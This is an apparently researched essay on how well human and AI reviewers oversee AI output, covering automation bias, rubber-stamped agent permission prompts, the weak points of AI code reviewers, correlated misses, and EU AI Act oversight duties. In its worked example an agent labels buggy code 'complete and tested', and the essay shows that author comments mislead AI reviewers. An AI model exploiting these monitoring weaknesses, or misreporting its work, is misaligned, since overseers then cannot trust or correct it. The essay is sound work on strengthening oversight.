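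A vigilance decrement would appear in Anthropic's results as a decline in performance during the session, but testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early, so fatigue cannot be the main explanation. The rarity of danger could lower performance from the start, but Wolfe's participants missed only 30% of their rare targets, while the testers missed 86%. The testers had coding to do, and many may not have searched for danger at all, whereas searching was the whole task for Wolfe's participants.

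It makes sense for reviewers to be somewhat lenient when dangerous actions are rare. Under the checking rule, though, a few seconds of reading can still be worthwhile if a single command could erase a company's records.

### Approval as a habit

Many users admit to approving commands without much thought. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said reading everything would defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

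Most respondents said they treated risky requests differently. For example, 77% said they looked more carefully when an action would write or delete something or give the agent extra privileges. Anthropic's testers were seldom this careful, either because they had less at stake or because people notice fewer risky requests than they think. People can only look harder at a deletion if they notice that the command deletes something.

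Other users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people still see.

People who stop approving each of an AI agent's actions can still oversee it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so more often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, experienced users also interrupted their agents more often. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble.

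Habits can also develop over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub over seven months. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

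Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because they would expect reviewers with justified trust to keep inspecting the code as closely as before. That expectation is doubtful, because if agents' code improved, a sensible reviewer would spend less time checking it and would have fewer faults to comment on. The researchers did not directly measure code quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule out an improvement.

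### Approving without believing

A programmer who reads "complete and tested" and approves the discount function has formed a false belief about the code. Someone who approves `rm -r data/orders` while thinking about the next task may have no belief about the command. The approval prompt contains no confident claim to accept, and the person may not have read it. At most, they are relying on an impression that the agent is usually safe.

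People can also miss defects after a real effort to check. In the *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) experiment, 36 participants oversaw agents, ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. They believed the work was sound and had reasons to, even if those reasons were inadequate.

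A more hesitant description of a command might help people who read it and trust the agent's tone, but not people who approve without reading. Anthropic's figures do not distinguish these two groups from each other or from testers who read the command but did not understand it. Researchers could distinguish them by hiding the prompt immediately after each approval and asking the tester what the command would have done. Testers who had no idea probably approved out of habit, while those who confidently described something harmless had formed a mistaken belief.

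## Methods for helping reviewers catch errors

A programmer who approves `rm -r data/orders` without reading it needs different help from one who reads a discount function and misses the bug. Researchers have tried giving reviewers more information, changing when and how they think, making the output easier to judge, and adding another checker. With any of these methods, reviewers may catch more errors only because they reject more output, so a fair test also counts how much correct output they reject.

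### Warnings

Many chatbots display a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes", which doesn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people use AI advice and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it describes, such a warning made no difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses.

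Longer warnings can lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 500 American adults. One group of 116 saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, with examples of bad answers. Everyone then looked at the same five sample conversations about health. Those who read the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the disclaimer. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

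The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, not a significant difference). The experiment measured only attitudes, so it cannot show whether the cards would help people catch more errors. Skitka's flight simulation showed that lower trust does not guarantee more checking.

### Marking uncertain passages

A display of uncertainty could be more useful than a general warning if it showed people where to look. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before giving their own answer. Some saw the model's answer alone. Others also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading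 on individual words, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability.

| | No display | One score | Score for each step | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Own answers that were right | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. Shaded words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Readers may have taken the unshaded words as reliable, but a language model can give a high probability to a false word. The researchers chose not to select answers with good uncertainty estimates, so a display based on better estimates might help more.

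Scores for each step had a different drawback, because people who saw them checked less for themselves. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant said there was no need to check because the tool had summarized the key information.

### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested explanations and source links separately. In the study, 308 people answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system also answered each question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

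| | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 22% | 17% | 32% | 23% |

People rejected few wrong answers in any condition, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. With links, people took about 11 seconds longer per question when the AI was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong, possibly because some noticed that the links contradicted the answer.

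But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit for wrong answers. The links in the experiment were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links would help less if an AI system picked only pages that seemed to support its answer.

An explanation can expose an error if it gives the reader something to check. One wrong answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations like this one, compared with 17% of those with consistent explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

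Making explanations more persuasive does not help reviewers catch errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance mostly on wrong predictions, so they became worse at telling good predictions from bad ones.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for three quarters of the meals.

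In the usual design, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three worked about equally well, so the table combines their results.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
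| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing undid less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions. It barely changed overall performance, which suggests that people benefited less from the correct suggestions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that when it was right, people picked the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with the usual design and 67% with forcing.

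Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. People may also resist the methods that work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

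Berger and colleagues propose combining independent human and AI judgments instead of showing people the AI's advice. They report that this improves accuracy. A code reviewer has to see the code eventually, but the programmer at the shop could spend a few minutes listing the cases a discount code must handle before opening the agent's change. If the list included "same code, typed differently", checking that case would reveal the bug.

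### Accountability, training and planted errors

People may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues found no such effect when they imposed accountability on pilots. Money is not a reliable substitute. Small payments had a limited effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, and a bonus had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' study.

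General training in evaluating AI output did not stop the physicians in Pakistan from being misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's responses. Training people on a particular system's weaknesses looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues in which people received descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, they became better at detecting errors and relied on the system more appropriately. The shop could similarly tell reviewers that its agent often overlooks differences in how customers type things. It would have to keep this advice up to date, because a new model may fail in other ways.

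Experiencing an automated aid's failures can also help reviewers. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some participants encounter rare failures while they were learning to use an aid. Those participants later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely.

An organization can continue this training on the job by planting errors in real work and telling reviewers afterward whether they caught them. This restores the feedback that ordinary review lacks and makes errors less rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep looking once targets became rare again. In signal detection terms, people had become too lenient in what they accepted and the practice made them stricter, so it should also produce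 more false alarms.

Planted errors also measure how well reviewers do. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so an organization that plants only obvious errors will overestimate its reviewers. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), reviewers could find three of the eight planted defects only by comparing a claim with its evidence.

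Planting errors takes time, and someone has to make sure none of them stays in the finished product. A small number of planted errors also gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted bugs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%.

### Smaller changes and independent tests

A team can make the work easier to judge instead of trying to change the reviewer. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 real code changes, each with a known bug. The odds of finding the bug fell by about 41% for each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size. A reviewer that found 70% of the bugs in average-sized changes would find about 58% in changes one standard deviation larger on that scale. Changes that mixed code, tests and other kinds of files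 were also harder to review.

Yang and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar patterns for human reviewers, and they recommend splitting unrelated work into separate changes. They did not test whether splitting a large change helps. Splitting would also create more pull requests, and a reviewer who saw each part separately could miss a bug caused by how the parts interact.

A test is weaker evidence when its author also wrote the code. The agent at the shop tested a repeated code only in capitals, the one form its function handled properly. A tester who worked from the request alone would not have inherited the agent's assumptions, but might still not have thought of lowercase letters. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites research showing that when a prompt includes incorrect code, language models write tests that are less accurate and find fewer bugs.

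The developer in the case study also tested the tests by recreating each failure and confirming that the relevant test then failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," the developer said. At the shop, a programmer could remove the check for used codes and run the tests again. If the tests still passed, they would be no evidence that the check works.

Tests often let faulty code through. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted 14,446 patches by AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of programming problems. A stricter set of tests rejected 2,682 of them, or 19%. But strict tests can also reject good code, for example by requiring a particular error message that nobody asked for.

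A reviewer who suspects a bug can also ask for executable evidence, meaning a specific input and a record of what the program did with it. For example, if entering the discount code "save10" twice lowers the price twice, anyone can see that something is wrong. This can settle whether the bug is real, but a successful run shows only that the program handled that one input.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof can cover every possible input. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program meets it, and another program, called a proof checker, verifies each step. The reviewer no longer has to trust the proof's author or follow the reasoning, but still has to decide whether the specification matches what the shop wants.

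Suppose the agent proves this statement about its faulty function:

*If a customer enters a code that is already on the order's list of used codes, the function gives an error and leaves the total unchanged.*

The statement is true, so the proof checks. The bug remains because the list contains "SAVE10" and the customer typed "save10", which is not on the list. A better specification would be:

*Once a code has worked on an order, no text that the shop reads as the same code can work on that order again.*

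The faulty function does not meet this specification, so an attempt to prove that it does would fail and could help the agent find the bug. Even this specification would be wrong if the shop wanted each customer to use a code only once, because a customer could use the same code on another order.

The reviewer also has to check the proof's assumptions. A proof might hold only if the shop handles one request at a time, when a customer could send the same code from two browser windows at once. A few lines of specification may be much easier to read than hundreds of lines of code, but missing requirements are easy to overlook in either. The words "formally proved" could discourage a programmer from looking further even more than "complete and tested" does.

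### AI reviewers

A second AI system can check the work. This costs little and takes little of a person's time. Anthropic's automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, but bugs in plausible code can be much harder to recognize. Shen and colleagues tested this with 90 patches that AI agents wrote for Django, a tool for building websites. All had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three "effort" settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The table shows results for the largest and smallest models.

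| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 of 55 (47%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 of 55 (78%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 of 55 (64%) | 7 of 35 (20%) | $0.004 |
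| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | $0.008 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, screening them with Opus at medium effort would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

The paper discloses that Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that uses AI to review code, and that Zhang is also a member of the project. It also discloses that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, wrote the analysis programs, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. The paper concludes that no setting is a strong safeguard, although a developer of such a tool might be expected to report flattering results.

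For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, Claude judged that the failing test checked behavior that the original request did not require. If that is right, accepting many of those patches may have been reasonable, and the AI reviewers did better than the table suggests. But this judgment excuses many of Claude's own misses, and nobody independently checked it.

The AI reviewers' comments can be more useful than their verdicts. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the comments still described the defect, so a person who read only the verdict would miss that description.

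Yang and colleagues measured whether AI reviewers mentioned a known bug among their five most important comments, but did not count false alarms. Claude Opus 5, the best model they tested, mentioned 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on two large private company projects, where reviewers more often needed knowledge of the project that the changed lines did not show.

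Across the models, the AI reviewers opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time but correctly identified the bug only 56.2% of the time. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a comment in the code both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The comment at the top of the discount function could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way. A second checker, human or AI, might therefore do better by first seeing the code without the author's claims.

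Reviewers should probably read the code themselves before reading the AI's comments. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, experts who started from an AI-written review searched less of the remaining code.

### Why two checkers can miss the same defects

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, together they will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But some defects are harder to spot than others, so a defect that one reviewer misses is more likely to get past the other.

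Suppose 80 of 100 defects are easy to catch and 20 are hard. Each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, so each misses 4 + 16 = 20 defects.

| | Missed by each reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 80 easy defects | 4 | 0.2 |
| 20 hard defects | 16 | 12.8 |
| **All 100** | **20** | **13** |

The pair misses 13%, more than three times as many as the simple multiplication suggests. This happens even though neither reviewer influences the other. In general, if each misses 20%, the share missed by both is

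0.04 + 0.16r

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same defects, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing.

In Shen and colleagues' results, two AI reviewers' misses were strongly correlated. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If the misses had been independent, they would have shared about 13, but they shared 21, a correlation of about 0.57. The models may have missed the same patches because they come from the same developer, or because many of the patches were difficult or, as Claude judged, not really wrong.

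People and AI systems also miss some of the same bugs. In Yang and colleagues' collection, human reviewers had found half the bugs before the code was merged. The researchers chose this split, so it does not measure how good the humans were. Opus 5 missed 20% of the bugs that people had found and 36% of those they had missed. Overall, 18% of all the bugs got past both, compared with the 14% expected if their misses were independent. Opus 5 still found nearly two thirds of the bugs that people had missed.

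*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Combining the systems helped a great deal: the best one caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed all involved information deleted from a paper. The bug in the shop's first discount function was also an omission.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit for code. Combining five reviews from one model raised its detection rate from 57% to 62% at about 5.5 times the cost, and three reviews from different models did no better than three from the same model. Litvak counted everything the systems found, while Yang and colleagues counted only the top five comments in a combined review. Litvak's test also did not count false alarms, which increase as reviewers are added. If two reviewers each independently reject 10%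 of sound changes, at least one of them will reject 19%.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

Three of the experiments report how often reviewers rejected wrong output and how often they rejected right output. With both rates, one can calculate d′ before and after each change and distinguish a gain in sensitivity from a shift in the acceptance threshold.

| Change | Wrong output rejected | Right output rejected | d′ |
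|---|---|---|---|
| Shading uncertain words | 48% → 43% | 17% → 11% | 0.9 → 1.0 |
| Adding an explanation | 22% → 17% | 33% → 22% | −0.3 → −0.2 |
| Adding source links | 22% → 32% | 33% → 27% | −0.3 → 0.2 |
| Opus, low to high effort | 33% → 55% | 6% → 6% | 1.1 → 1.7 |
| Haiku, low to medium effort | 22% → 36% | 6% → 20% | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| Adding Haiku (high) to Opus (medium) | 53% → 62% | 6% → 11–17% | 1.6 → 1.2–1.5 |

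The last row counts a patch as rejected if either model rejected it. It gives a range because the two models may have rejected some of the same correct patches. All the figures are rough, especially those for the AI reviewers, which are based on only 35 correct patches.

Source links and Opus's extra effort improved sensitivity most clearly. Both gave the reviewer more evidence about the specific output. Shaded words and explanations mainly made people more likely to accept the output. Extra effort at the medium setting made Haiku more likely to judge patches wrong, but no better at telling wrong patches from right. Adding Haiku as a second reviewer had a similar effect.

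Tests and descriptions of known failures, like source links, should help reviewers tell right output from wrong when they give evidence about the specific output under review. General warnings give no such evidence, so they should change only how readily reviewers reject output, whether it is right or wrong. Cognitive forcing seems to have both effects to some degree, since people rejected more wrong suggestions but apparently made less use of right ones.

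Making reviewers more suspicious can still help if they are too lenient, as Anthropic's testers were with dangerous commands. But when most output is sound, it can lead them to reject a lot of good work. If 10 of every 100 patches are wrong, raising Haiku's effort from low to medium would catch about 1.5 more of the wrong ones and reject about 13 more good ones. Raising Opus's effort from low to high would catch about 2.2 more wrong patches without rejecting more good ones, and would cost an extra $7.60 per 100 reviews.

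## Whether human review can serve as a safeguard

Organizations often respond to worries about an AI system by promising that a person will check its output. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this promise as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI. How much protection it gives depends on several assumptions about the reviewer.

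### The argument and its premises

1. The reviewer can recognize a wrong output.
2. The reviewer looks closely enough to do so.
3. The reviewer judges independently of what the system says.
4. The reviewer has the time and authority to refuse the output.
5. Therefore, the reviewer will stop wrong outputs before they do harm.

Human review can miss most wrong outputs even when each of the four premises usually holds. Suppose a reviewer would recognize 80% of wrong outputs on a close look, looks closely at 70% of those, trusts their own judgment over the system's in 80% of the cases that remain, and is free to refuse the output in 90% of those. The reviewer then stops 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 40%, of wrong outputs. Training the reviewer to recognize every wrong output on a close look would raise this only to about 50%.

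### Recognizing a wrong output

Reviewers can see only some of the errors in AI output by reading it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal documents drafted by AI. A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, but nothing in the text shows that the system left out an important one. The paper concludes that reviewing the output cannot reveal such gaps "even in principle" and that the lawyer has to redo the research.

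That goes a little too far, because a lawyer who already knows the leading case will notice that it is missing. But the lawyer has to supply that knowledge, just as the shop's programmer has to think of a customer entering a code twice. Bainbridge warned that people can lose such knowledge once a machine does the everyday work.

Reviewers can also misjudge how often a system is right. When researchers observed police in London using live facial recognition, officers judged the computer's matches to be correct about three times as often as they really were.

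### Looking closely and judging independently

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the crash in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on flawed assumptions about oversight. The paper notes that US investigators also faulted Uber for not doing enough to make sure the driver was watching the road. Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands, likewise had little reason to look at them in their task.

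People who review AI output may still defer to it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians used scans to diagnose torn knee ligaments. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of their errors, so it doesn't show whether the assistance caused more than it prevented.

Evidence from real workplaces is harder to interpret. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a program called HART to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. The European Data Protection Supervisor calls the officers' frequent agreement with it a classic case of automation bias, but officers would also often agree with a program that was usually right.

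Some evidence suggests that reviewers can also exercise independent judgment. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose screening program had displayed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike many reviewers, they had information about each case besides the score.

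### Time and authority to refuse

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could officially change the program's choice, but according to the EDPS, they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan quoted in *Green* (Hindi, 2025), says that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

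Human review can also fail as a safeguard if reviewers don't want to protect the people affected. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a program compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but management rewarded them for the number they issued, and many notices went out without proper review. The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

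An organization can test these premises. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes indicators for software, and several of them match steps in the argument.

| Premise | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Can recognize errors | Share of planted faults that the reviewer finds without help |
| Has time to look | Typical review time, compared with the time available |
| Judges independently | Share of decisions where the reviewer recorded a judgment before seeing the system's, and how often the two differed |
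| Can refuse | Time taken to stop the system in a drill |

The paper adds that an operator who never overrides a system with a known error rate above zero is not really reviewing. This is true only if the operator has reviewed enough cases. If 1% of outputs are wrong, an operator who reviews 50 has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Laws have often required a person to be involved without saying how good the review must be. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which requires oversight to be effective. Someone who steps in only occasionally may provide effective oversight, and taking part in every decision does not guarantee it.

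The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products. A coding agent at an online shop would not normally be high-risk.

The Act divides the duties between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, as appropriate, to:

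- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the law calls "automation bias";
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output; and
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The two articles address most of the argument's premises, although Article 14 does not mention how much time a reviewer should have.

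A stricter rule covers AI that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could have some of the worst consequences.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also weakened a separate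 duty on staff training, so providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

### Awareness as a remedy

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe Article 14 of the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that making overseers aware of the bias is a weak remedy, and that providers may treat this duty as only a requirement to include a notice in the instructions. The experiments on general warnings and on instructions to check support their concern.

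The duty also falls only on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. The provider controls the system's design and instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles and under what conditions. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could still read it as requiring deployers to address the causes they control.

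Enforcement would be difficult even if the law were clear about who is responsible. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves bias, because a careful reviewer could have made the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, including when a reviewer made each decision. A record of hundreds of decisions, each made within seconds, would be stronger evidence than any single decision.

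A court would also need to know what the right decision was, which is sometimes unclear. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The provider's fairness standard requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the standard, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who let the result stand might have deferred to the system or reasonably concluded that the numbers were too small to prove anything.

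Focusing on a single bias can cause problems. A provider that wants to avoid blame could encourage reviewers to doubt everything, which would lead them to reject more correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. They also want Article 14 to be read as requiring effective measures. This would be an improvement, but the regulator would still have to assess whether the measures work. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that regulators have no better means of verifying an overseer's ability than a company's clients do.

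### Official guidance since 2025

The most detailed official advice, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), goes well beyond awareness of automation bias. It asks EU institutions whether they limit each reviewer's workload, let reviewers stop the system without fear of reprisal, and regularly test how well reviewers decide without the system's help. It also recommends planting errors, measuring the share that reviewers detect, and having more than one person independently check decisions with serious effects. An institution that did all this would have evidence for or against most of the premises. But the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance.

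The EDPS also warns that oversight is no "silver bullet". Under the checklist, an institution should fix the underlying problem before putting into use a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that on 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, involving a person does not change a system's classification under the draft. A company therefore could not avoid the rules for a high-risk hiring tool just by having a manager approve the tool's choices. The Commission must still issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

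*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) proposes questions an auditor could use to check whether the awareness duty is met, such as whether a hiring tool shows several alternatives instead of one prediction and whether more than one person oversees each case.

### How oversight rules can protect flawed systems

Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Of the 41 policies on government algorithms that Green examined, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized that officials could use their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. In Green's view, people generally cannot provide the protection these policies promise, and the promise makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should reject.

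Green gives the example of a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to use it with discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the scores if they aren't allowed to change sentences, and that the court's doubts still matter if they are.

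Human review can also shift blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators had done poor work, but they had not chosen the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the people who designed or bought the system.

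Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

Green's examples show that officials have used oversight to defend doubtful systems. They do not show how often an agency would have rejected a system if it could not promise human review, which is harder to find out. The evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is also not consistent enough to support Green's argument, as the Allegheny County workers show.

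### What imperfect review can still do

A reviewer who misses many errors may prevent enough of them to be worth employing. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the main US food assistance program, with AI flagging cases for people to check. Even if reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, checking those cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions within the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised this to 24. However, the 60% rate is an assumption, and reviewers have an easier job when a system points to possible errors than when it presents its own answer as correct.

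Green could accept this result, because the value of review depends on the alternative. Suppose officials make 10,000 benefit decisions a year and get 500 wrong. An AI system would get 1,000 wrong, and reviewers would catch 300 of those without adding errors of their own. If the agency would use the system anyway, review is clearly worthwhile, because it reduces the wrong decisions from 1,000 to 700. But if the agency adopts the system only because it can promise review, the public ends up with 700 wrong decisions instead of 500.

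People can also catch errors that automated checks miss. The Allegheny County workers sometimes recognized scores that the program had calculated wrongly. Anthropic's testers added very little to its automated check, but a reviewer who knows what the user wants may notice more. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one layer of a larger system for managing risk. On this view, a reviewer need not catch everything, but the other layers must work without relying on the reviewer.

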